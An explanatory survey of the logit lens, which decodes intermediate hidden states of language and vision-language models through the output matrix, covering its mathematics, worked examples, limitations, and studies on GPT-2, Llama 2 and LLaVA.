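# The logit lens: reading object and attribute words from the intermediate layers of language and vision-language models

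## How the logit lens works

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting how a language model arrives at its next word. The model processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Normally only the last layer's result passes through the output matrix, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for words. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the results of earlier layers, producing a ranked list of words for each one. Northeastern's *Week 1*, notes for a university course on interpretability, illustrates this with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top word changes with depth from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn", and finally to "trumpet".

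Researchers first used the technique on text-only models and have since applied it to vision-language models, which take a picture along with a prompt. In these models, the lists can contain the names of objects in the picture, or of their colours and patterns. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Hidden Life of Tokens* that such words rank highest shortly before the final layer, which favours words like "a" and "this" instead. Whether this means that the model recognised something and then failed to mention it depends on what the procedure computes.

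### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The logit lens got its name in work on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Longer words are often split into several tokens, so a ranked list may show only the beginning of a word. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to a photograph of a person in a patterned sweater, and the lists contained "swe" and "diam". They made an educated guess that "diam" was the start of "diamond".

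The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it has learned for that token. In the largest GPT-2 this list has 1,600 entries. The vectors, one for each position in the text, then pass through the layers, of which the same model has 48. A layer does two things at each position. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part applies a learned transformation to the position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. The layer adds both results to it:

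h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the hidden state, the model's vector for one position after layer l, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention part and the feed-forward part. The running sum at one position is called the residual stream. In these models, a causal mask restricts attention so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

Two operations turn the last hidden state into scores. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix, W_U, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the normalised hidden state by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The logit is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities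 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

### Taking a reading

The lens performs these closing operations on a hidden state from any layer l:

p_l = softmax(W_U N(h_l))

N stands for the final normalisation and p_l for the reading, the probability distribution over the vocabulary that comes out. In practice the steps are these:

1. Run the model on an input in the ordinary way and save the hidden state at the chosen position after the chosen layer.
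2. Apply the final normalisation to it, with the parameters the model uses at the end.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one logit per token.
4. Apply softmax, and sort the tokens by probability.

Repeating this for every layer and position produces a grid of readings, and a single run of the model supplies all the hidden states for it. The lens needs no training because it uses the model's existing output head. In *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) contrast the lens with the usual alternative, a probe, which is a separate classifier that researchers train for each layer on examples with labels chosen in advance.

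Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the formula so that its assumption is visible. The model's real output depends on h_l plus everything the later layers add to it, and the lens sets those additions to zero. A reading after layer 20 of a 32-layer model is therefore the output that would result if the last twelve layers contributed nothing. The model never runs this way, and its middle layers may not hold information in the format that the unembedding matrix requires, which is one reason a reading can mislead. The lens also always produces a top token, because softmax turns any vector into probabilities that add up to one.

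### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and each hidden state has two entries. The unembedding matrix holds the vectors (2, 0) for "dog", (1, 1) for "red" and (0, 2) for "a". This example leaves out the normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose a middle layer produces the hidden state (1.5, 0.5). The logit for "dog" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, the logit for "red" is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the logit for "a" is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The later layers then add (−0.5, 1.5), which makes the final hidden state (1, 2). This reverses the order of the logits, which are now 2 for "dog", 3 for "red" and 4 for "a".

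| Token | Vector | Middle logit | Middle probability | Middle rank | Final logit | Final probability | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 3 |
| red | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 2 |
| a | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

The lens ranks "dog" first at the middle layer, but the model outputs "a", so someone who saw only the output would have no hint of "dog".

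A word can fall in the logit lens's ranking even if the hidden state loses none of what supported it. If the later layers instead add (0, 1.5), leaving the first entry unchanged, the final state is (1.5, 2) and the logits are 3, 3.5 and 4. "Dog" has the same logit as before, but it drops from first place to last, and its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.19, because the logits of the other two tokens rose.

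### Measures

The top-1 reading is the single most probable token. In the example above, it is "dog" at the middle layer and "a" at the final layer. It is easy to print in a grid, but it omits the probabilities of all the other tokens.

A token's rank gives more information than the top-scoring token alone. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, number the tokens from 1, for the highest score, up to the size of the vocabulary, so a word that many papers would call "highly ranked" has a small rank number. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a token at rank 500 is within the top one percent but still far from being the model's next word. An object or colour may correspond to several tokens, so a study needs a rule for combining their ranks. Veikherman and colleagues take the best rank among the variants.

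Probability measures how strongly a reading favours a token, but it depends on the scale of the hidden state as well as its direction. Doubling the middle state in the example to (3, 1) gives logits of 6, 4 and 2, which raises the probability of "dog" from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the ranks. In a real model the final normalisation fixes the scale, so a lens that omits it can give a high probability just because the vector is long.

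The last of the common measures compares whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from p is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

with the sum running over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and grows as q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. With the final output as p and the middle reading as q, the example in the table gives about 1.15 with natural logarithms, or 1.66 bits. Exchanging p and q generally changes the result (it happens not to here, because the two distributions mirror each other), so a KL value means little until one knows which distribution served as the reference.

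### The 2020 post on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) named the technique in *interpreting GPT*, after running GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printing the top-1 readings at every other layer. The very early layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. Some positions skipped a stage. After "an aut", for instance, "oreceptor" appeared before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and the readings later settled on a comma, where the real text has "billion". The readings converge on the model's own output, whether or not that output is right.

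Another test text begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and its second sentence repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next token, but the word ranked poorly at that position until the very last layers. The model eventually copied the earlier word, so it must have had some route to it all along, but the lens did not reveal the word at that position for most of the layers.

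With the final output as the reference for KL divergence, the input seemed to vanish abruptly in the first layer. Readers objected to this choice of reference, and Nostalgebraist later added more plots in response. With the input as the reference, there was still a jump, but a far smaller one. The added plots for the first occurrence of "plasma" showed that the token kept a relatively good rank at that position through many layers. Nostalgebraist tentatively guessed that early layers might preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can fetch them. However, "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract, a counterexample from the same post, did not survive nearly so well.

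According to the post, the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". Kongmanee (2025) likewise notes in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* that a layer may contain the correct answer even when the lens performs poorly, since some other decoder might extract it. "Plasma" seems to be such a case.

A few months before the logit lens appeared, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, fed every hidden layer of BERT, Google's text model, into BERT's own output layer. In most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers returned more than 80 percent of the input tokens correctly, though BERT-large was an exception. Given the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 reproduced it word for word. In GPT-2, by contrast, the readings almost never looked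 like the input. This difference fits the models' training, since BERT learns to restore masked words in place, while GPT-2 learns to output the next word. A reading therefore reflects the task that the output layer learned, which makes it harder to interpret at positions where the model never learned to produce an output.

### Images as input

A common type of vision-language model connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small adapter network. Neo and colleagues describe how LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model of this type, processes a picture. The system crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The image encoder then produces one vector per patch. It comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar vectors for matching pictures and texts. The adapter maps the patch vectors to the size that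 the language model takes as input. The language model receives all 576 in sequence, along with the vectors for the words of the prompt, and its layers process both in the same way. In the seven-billion-parameter version, the language model contains more than 95 percent of the parameters.

Li and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a system message, which may be empty, followed by the image vectors and then the user's question. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. The logit lens can therefore be applied at two quite different kinds of position.

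An image position holds a vector derived from the picture. In LLaVA-1.5, each vector comes from one patch, but other designs, such as InstructBLIP, first condense the picture with an adapter, so an image position need not match any one patch. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the image comes before the question, so the causal mask keeps the question out of the hidden states at image positions. At any given layer, the patch that shows a car therefore gives the same reading whether the user asks about the car's colour or the number of trees. The content of that hidden state can come only from the picture, what the networks learned in training, and any system message. A patch vector may carry information from elsewhere in the picture before the language model receives it, because attention in the image encoder runs in all directions.

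It is less clear what a decoded word means at an image position. The language model in LLaVA was trained on conversations about images, but never to predict a next token at an image patch. Neo and colleagues note that decoding the adapter's output directly through the vocabulary gives nothing meaningful, and they find it surprising that readable words appear in later layers. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the resulting distribution as a description of the patch's visual content. *LatentLens* (2026), which compares the hidden state with stored representations of text instead of using the output layer, has examples that do not fit that interpretation. At one patch, its own method returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato", which looks like a continuation of "couch" rather than a description of the patch. The model apparently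 sometimes predicts a next word even at image positions, where there is none to predict. A sensible object word at a patch is still informative, but an odd one does not show that the model failed to register the object.

A generation position is a place from which the model predicts the next word of its answer. The first is the last token of the prompt, and each word the model writes adds another. The model was trained on its output at these positions, and the lens reading approximates its next-word choice at an earlier layer. That choice depends on the picture, the question and every word already written. Suppose a model is describing a brown dog on a red sofa. After "A brown", the next word should be "dog". After "A brown dog is lying on", it should be "a". A poor rank for "sofa" at either point does not show that the model missed the sofa, because the word is not due yet. Li and colleagues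 therefore follow each chosen word through the whole answer and record its rank at every layer and step.

The readings at the patch that shows the sofa stay the same throughout generation, because the model computes that patch's hidden states before it writes anything. So "sofa" may rank first at the patch without ranking first at any generation position, and a high rank in one place does not establish a high rank in the other. Readings at the patch help assess whether the language model holds information about the sofa in a form that its output layer can decode, while readings at the generation positions help assess whether the word is a candidate for the answer.

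Much of the interest in both comes from the hope of reducing errors in image descriptions. One such error is object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that describes a woman with a mobile phone sitting on a bench when there is no bench. The paper introduces a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object. Lower is better for both. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the same two formulas.

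## What theory says a reading can mean

### Deleting the later layers

In the worked example, the middle hidden state (1.5, 0.5) read as "dog", and the later layers then added (−0.5, 1.5), so the model answered "a". For a model with L layers, the final hidden state is

h_L = h_l + u_(l+1) + u_(l+2) + … + u_L

where u_j, the update from layer j, is the sum of that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. Setting every update after layer l to zero leaves h_l, so a reading is exactly what the model would output if someone deleted those layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

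Many descriptions of the lens claim more than this. *interpreting GPT* says it shows what GPT "believes" after each step, with the word in quotation marks. A figure caption in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the reading "the current belief of the model". *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes it as what the model "knows" at a layer, beside the equation that removes the later updates.

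Training shaped layer l to give layer l+1 a useful input, and only the last layer's result had to work as input to the output matrix. Suppose the later layers in the example add (−0.5, 1.5) on every input. This lowers the logit of "dog" by 1 and raises that of "a" by 3, so "dog" needs a lead of more than 4 at the middle layer to win at the end, but its lead is only 2. The state (1.5, 0.5) would then always lead to "a", so it would be odd to call it a belief in "dog".

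Belrose and colleagues object to the word "belief" for another reason. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew the direction could profit by betting against the agent. They found that the lens systematically gives some tokens higher probabilities than the final layer does, so a bettor who knew which tokens could profit by betting against the lens's readings.

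### A word can be present but unreadable

Information about a word is *present* in a hidden state if some procedure could recover it. It is *readable* if the model's own output layer ranks the word highly. It is *used* if changing it changes what later layers compute or what the model answers. The lens measures only readability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly notes that the lens tests alignment with one linear projection, not whether a concept is linearly decodable in general.

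A rotation can make information unreadable to the logit lens without removing it from the state. Rotating the state (1.5, 0.5) by 90 degrees, which maps (x, y) to (−y, x), gives (−0.5, 1.5). The logits are then −1 for "dog", 1 for "red" and 3 for "a", so the top reading changes from "dog" to "a", and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.02. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer that maps (x, y) to (y, −x) recovers (1.5, 0.5) and makes "dog" the top reading again.

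The 2020 post raised this possibility for GPT-2 itself. A model could conceivably perform the same computation but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return nonsense for it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), a paper on compressing models, proved a related theorem. Multiplying the input embeddings by a rotation Q, and adjusting the weights to match, rotates every hidden state but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Each layer's input weights undo the rotation, its output weights reapply it before the result joins the residual stream, and the model's output matrix undoes it at the end. The normalisation still works because it divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change.

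The lens still works under this theorem alone, because the output matrix changes along with the hidden states. The two match at every layer, so the readings stay the same. The lens fails only if the rotation differs between layers, and residual connections make this difficult. They add a layer's output to an existing vector, so both must use the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026) therefore requires one rotation for the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, while *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) modifies the residual connections so that it can use rotations without changing the model. An ordinary model lacks these modifications, so to rotate (1.5, 0.5) it would have to add (−2, 1), and it would have to add a different vector for every other state.

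(Models such as GPT-2 normalise with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, so arbitrary rotations no longer pass through. Ashkboos and colleagues get around it by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.)

A model can nevertheless learn to work with a rotation in the middle. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), Oskin trained 12-layer models of GPT-2's smallest size with a fixed rotation halfway up, the same quarter-turn of each adjacent pair of entries as above. A training penalty also pushed the first six layers' readings to be unrelated to the final answer and the last six layers' readings to match it. All nine runs with both the rotation and the penalty produced usable models about as good as ordinary ones. With the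 penalty but no rotation, only two of eight runs finished. The experiment shows that a working language model can do half its processing in a form that the lens cannot read. It is not a pure test of the 2020 thought experiment, because the penalty also helped make the early states unreadable.

Counting tasks provide a naturally occurring example. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that probes recover the number of items in a prompt almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from the hidden states where the items appear, even though the model's output head gives the wrong number. However, the model produces its answer from the last position, so part of the failure could come from moving the count there.

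### Why the output layer can read earlier states

If states can be unreadable, we need to explain why the lens works as often as it does. The 2020 post offers two reasons, both of them arguments rather than experimental results. The first is the residual connection. A layer that adds nothing passes its input on unchanged, so it is easy for a layer to learn to preserve its input. A direction that means "dog" at one layer will therefore tend to keep that meaning at later layers unless training favors changing it.

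The second reason is weight decay, a training rule that penalises the sum of the squared weights. A change of size 1 made by one layer adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change split equally across four layers adds 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. Weight decay should therefore lead the model to make many small changes in the same direction. According to the post, we would then expect early layers to resemble the input and a gradual shift to the output, but the readings did not show this.

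The theory behind weight decay is still limited. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) proves that stronger weight decay lowers an upper bound on the variance of a linear layer's output, and presents this as one possible effect, not a complete model of training. Limiting how much each layer's output varies would help the lens, but it does not imply that the layers divide one computation among themselves.

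Belrose and colleagues tested the idea of gradual refinement more directly. Write Loss(h) for the model's prediction error if it decoded the state h. When the updates are small,

Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_l) + Σ u_j · g_j

where g_j is the gradient at layer j, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Training should therefore favour updates that point against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, they did so at least 95 percent of the time in every layer. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in size, which is far more than chance in a space with eight million dimensions but still small. By the square of the cosine, less than 0.3 percent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. Each layer does improve the current guess a little, then, but most of what it writes does something else.

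They also removed the layers of the same model one at a time. Removing the first ruined the predictions, while removing any other single layer barely affected the average error. This is close to a test of the lens at the penultimate layer, where a reading skips only the last layer. A reading at layer 20 skips twelve, and they did not test removing that many. An average can also hide large changes at particular positions. In Oskin's ordinary models, the eventual top token first ranked first and stayed there at layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and at 39 percent of positions it did so only at the final layer. These models are small, and only five of nine training runs produced a usable one, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

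Oskin also argues that a model benefits when its intermediate work is unreadable. Attention averages vectors from different positions, so if those vectors contained next-word predictions, the averaging would blur the predictions together. To test this, Oskin rotated these vectors by 10 degrees towards the directions the output matrix reads. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging across positions, the two rotations did almost equal damage. The result comes from one preprint on small models, but it gives a plausible reason why the lens so often fails in early layers even though residual connections favour it.

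### A readable word can go unused

Suppose that in the worked example the later layers take only the second entry of the hidden state as input. Given 0.5, they add (−0.5, 1.5). If the first entry changes from 1.5 to 0.5, the middle state becomes (0.5, 0.5) and all three logits equal 1, so "dog" no longer leads. The later layers still add the same vector, and the final state (0, 2) still gives "a". "Dog" was readable from the original middle state, but no later layer used it and the answer did not depend on it.

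The change did lower the final logit of "dog" from 2 to 0, because the residual stream carries the first entry directly to the output. If "a" had been only slightly ahead, this drop could have decided the answer. An experiment that alters a readable word should therefore distinguish a direct effect on the output from a change in what the later layers do.

When a word leads at one layer and then falls, the later layers may still have used it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks a word's probability through the layers of a 28-layer model that has been instructed not to say it. When the model obeys, the probability rises until about layer 25 and then drops, and when the model disobeys, it keeps rising. A layer that pushes down one particular word presumably has some information about which word to push down, which would be a way of using it. But the probability could also drop because a layer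 raised other words for unrelated reasons, and the reading cannot show which happened.

*PatchLens* (2026) also warns that a model can rely on information that never shows up as a top token. For these reasons, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats readability as "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs it with experiments that change the hidden states.

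### How one update changes the logits

Leave the normalisation aside for a moment. The logit of a token is the product of the final hidden state with the token's vector w. Since the final state is a sum, so is the logit:

logit_w = w · h_l + w · u_(l+1) + … + w · u_L

An update u therefore changes each token's logit by w · u. In the worked example, the update (−0.5, 1.5) changes the logit of "dog" by 2 × (−0.5) = −1, "red" by −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, and "a" by 2 × 1.5 = +3.

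Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an update's contribution to one token's logit means little until it is compared with its contribution to another's. An update u changes the logit of token w relative to that of token v by (w − v) · u, which is +4 for "a" relative to "dog". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compare tokens this way and then divide each attention update among the input words. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and their method attributes this difference mainly to "report", the noun the verb must agree with.

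Normalisation complicates the sum. A common version divides the hidden state by s, the root mean square of its entries, and s depends on every update at once:

logit_w = (w · h_l + w · u_(l+1) + … + w · u_L) / s(h_L)

Here w includes the normalisation's learned factors. An update can now change a token's logit even when its product with the token's vector is zero. For example, the update (0, 1.5) has a zero product with the vector for "dog", but it increases the state's second component, which raises s from 1.12 in the middle state (1.5, 0.5) to 1.77 in the final state (1.5, 2). The normalised logit of "dog" therefore falls by more than a third, from 3 / 1.12 = 2.68 to 3 / 1.77 = 1.70.

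The usual remedy is to hold s at its value in the final state, which makes the contributions add up exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze this divisor along with the other nonlinear parts of several models and reproduced their final vectors with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. The reproduction holds only for the input at which Golden froze the values. It accounts for that input's output but does not predict what would happen without a given layer, because removing the layer would change both s and the inputs to all later layers.

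The frozen sum and the lens can also disagree. In the example just given, the update's frozen contribution to "dog" is zero, but the lens logit drops from 2.68 to 1.70 because the lens recomputes s at each layer. A word's logit can therefore fall even if no layer's update contributed negatively to it.

Large contributions can also mislead. Oskin found that, with the divisor frozen, the last few feed-forward layers supplied almost all of the answer's logit and attention almost none. But attention brings in the information that the feed-forward layers work on, and in the sum, that information counts only towards the layer that finally writes it in a readable form. When Oskin trained models to make every layer point towards the final answer, the feed-forward layers contributed +9,103 to the answer's logit and attention contributed −8,113, compared with a feed-forward total of +255 in an ordinary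 model. Benchmark scores stayed near normal, so these large contributions had mostly cancelled out.

### Further distortions

Normalisation can also distort a single reading. If the state (1.5, 0.5) has a third entry that affects the logits only through s, "dog" has a probability of 0.69 when that entry is 0. Raising the entry to 10 makes s more than six times as large, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor and lowers the probability to 0.39, though the ranks stay the same. Belrose and colleagues note that hidden states often contain a few entries with very high variance, spread unevenly across layers, so a change in a word's probability from one layer to the next may have little to do with that word.

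All the hidden states at a layer may also share a constant vector. Suppose every state at the middle layer includes (1, 0). This vector adds 2 to the logit of "dog" and 1 to that of "red" for every input. Subtracting it from (1.5, 0.5) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which gives all three tokens the same logit, so the reading "dog" came entirely from the constant.

The same problem arises when the later layers add some fixed amount on average, because the model may rely on that amount but the lens sets it to zero. Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice for this reason. Their first correction adds a learned constant for each layer, and their tuned lens also includes a learned matrix. Comparing readings from different inputs at the same layer offers some protection without any training. A word that ranks equally highly for a photograph of a dog and one of an empty street probably doesn't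 describe the picture.

The logits of different tokens do not vary independently either. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 1,600 entries in each hidden state, so before normalisation at most 1,600 logits can vary freely and the rest follow from them. In the example, the vector for "red", (1, 1), is halfway between those for "dog" and "a", so its logit is always the average of theirs. "Red" can therefore never come first on its own, however closely the state relates to redness. In a real model, an update that raises the logit for "dog" will also raise those of tokens with similar vectors, perhaps "puppy" or "dogs". Five related words at the top of a reading may thus reflect only one piece of information.

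Finally, a reading covers one token, but many words take several. *Semantic Gravity Wells* scores such a word by its first token. This is practical, but other words may start with the same token. For example, the earlier "diam" could begin "diameter" as well as "diamond". The probability of a two-token word is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and a model computes the second factor only after receiving the first token as input. At a generation position, researchers can supply the first token and take another reading. At an image position, the model never writes a first token, so researchers have to guess the rest of the word.

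## Readings in text-only language models

### Feed-forward layers and groups of related words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the output matrix to what feed-forward layers write. A feed-forward output is a weighted sum,

m = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_n v_n

where the vectors v_i stay the same after training and the weights c_i depend on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the output matrix gives a score for every token, so each vector has its own ranked list of words.

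Geva and colleagues sampled ten vectors per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The students matched 37 percent of GPT-2's top tokens to a pattern, compared with 16 percent for random vectors of similar size. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55 and 23 percent.

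A layer's complete output was harder to interpret than its parts. In GPT-2, the students matched 46 percent of the complete output's top tokens to a pattern, but only 12 percent to a pattern other than "common words or punctuation".

The same study examined how words gain and lose first place in a reading, using a 24-layer GPT-2 and 2,000 test examples. When a word took first place and kept it, each of the ten largest weighted vectors added 1.3 to its logit on average. When a word lost first place, each still added about 0.1 on average. Words therefore seem to lose first place mainly because the logits of other words rise, as happened to "dog" when the later layers added (0, 1.5) in the worked example. In the last few layers, however, some vectors strongly lowered the leading word's logit. Vectors that favour very common words appeared at every depth.

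The word lists also helped predict what the vectors do. Geva and colleagues picked ten vectors whose lists contained words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their weights at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

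Meta trained Llama 2 on text that was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, yet the model can answer in Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether it uses English as an intermediate step. Each of their prompts has an obvious next word that belongs to only one language. In the translation task, a prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur", which the model should translate as 花 ("flower"). The other two tasks were to repeat a word and to fill in a word missing from a sentence.

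For the Chinese tests, the researchers chose words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the lens at the last position of the prompt.

In the translation and missing-word tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and later declined, while the Chinese word's probability overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama 2 showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, from another company. Tests with German, French and Russian gave the same sequence. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probabilities of the Chinese and English tokens rose together.

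Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the hidden states align with the vocabulary's token vectors, on a scale where a typical token scores 100 percent. In the 80-layer model, this figure stayed near 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 percent as the Chinese word replaced the English one. In the middle layers, much of the hidden state therefore lay in directions that barely affect a reading, and the lens gave "flower" a high probability based on only a small part of what the state contained.

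"Do Llamas Work in English?" deliberately avoids the tuned lens. That lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it could learn to turn an internal "flower" into 花 and hide the effect being studied.

### Code, arithmetic, images and sound

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to ordinary text and other kinds of input. They proposed that a model gives similar hidden states to inputs with the same meaning, whatever their form, and that these states lie close to words from the model's main training language.

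They tested the first part by comparing hidden states directly, without the lens. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar states than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. They then used the lens on 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. In Llama 3, the lens gave a higher probability to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token after layer 17 and until layer 31.

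English words also appeared where the correct output was a symbol. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next, although "and" would be an error there. Where a function call needed a particular value, the middle layers gave a higher probability to the name of the argument, such as "end". English did not clearly lead for sums such as "4=1+", where Llama 3 gave the numeral and the English number word similar probabilities until about layer 25, when the numeral became more probable.

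A test on grammatical roles shows why such readings need a baseline. Llama 3 nearly always ranked "agent" above "recipient" and "theme", whichever role the next name would play. The correct role ranked first only after Wu and colleagues subtracted each word's average probability at that layer. In Llama 2, the correct role did not rank first even after this subtraction.

The study also covered LLaVA and SALMONN, which processes sound. Matching images and captions had more similar hidden states than mismatched pairs, as did matching sounds and labels. With pictures of a single plain colour, the correct colour word was the top reading at just over 20 percent of LLaVA's image positions in the best layers. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but the top reading was still wrong at nearly 80 percent of positions.

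To find out whether this shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states using vectors for English words:

| Input | Change to the hidden states | Intended result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums such as "4=1+3" | Add the difference between states for "two" and "three" | "4=1+2+1" | Over 90 percent success at best |
| 159 Python calls of the form "range(end)" | Add the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" | "range(0, end)" | 67 percent success at best |
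| 48 tests with two-colour images | Replace the states for one colour with the vector for a new colour word minus the old one | The model names the new colour and the untouched one | Over 80 percent success at best |
| 1,000 animal sounds | Add the vector for another animal minus the original | A different answer to whether the animal is a mammal | Probability moved in the intended direction |

The sums are weaker evidence than the sound test. Once the model has written "2", it receives that "2" as input, so it could add "+1" just by completing the equation. In the sound test, the inserted animal name is not itself the answer, so later layers must have used it to arrive at "yes" or "no". All four tests show that a model can use an English word's direction when someone inserts it. They do not show how much the model relied on the words that the lens found there beforehand. Measuring that would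 require removing those words.

### Romanised words

Intermediate readings in Latin script are not always English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script without translating it. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, its later layers return "ka", "adu" and "va". These pieces approximate the sound of the Malayalam word, "kaduva", which is more useful for transliteration than the English word "tiger".

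They then followed Llama-3.1-8B as it converted 130 Malayalam words into five other scripts. At each of the last ten layers, they counted the steps at which a romanised piece was the top reading with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for all five target scripts, and the other models they tested showed the same pattern.

In separate experiments, Gurgurov and colleagues changed the script of a model's answers. They averaged the hidden states for sentences in Latin script and for the same sentences in their usual script, then added the difference between the averages at every layer. This switched the script in both directions, but more reliably from Latin to non-Latin. They also copied the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, between runs in the two scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of five heads throughout the answer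 switched every Latin-script answer in the Hindi test to Devanagari. No small group of heads stood out in the opposite direction.

The paper concludes that Latin script is a kind of default and that non-Latin output depends on a few dedicated components. The experiments support this for the choice of script. They do not show whether a model needs the romanised pieces to transliterate a word, because none of them removed those pieces and checked whether transliteration failed.

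### A shared concept or an English vocabulary?

Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the model's hidden state holds a concept that belongs to no language but lies closest to an English token, though they add that the concepts themselves are biased towards English. The other possibility is that the model chooses an English word first and then translates it.

A state with no preference for English can still give an English reading. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents the concept of a flower and the second represents language, with negative values for English and positive for Chinese. Let the token vectors be (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for 花. A state of (1, 0) contains the concept and nothing about language, but its logits are 2 for "flower" and 1 for 花. The reading is "flower" because that token's vector has the larger concept entry. If later layers add (0, 1) to select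 Chinese, the logits become 1 and 2, and the reading changes to 花 even though no layer has translated an English word.

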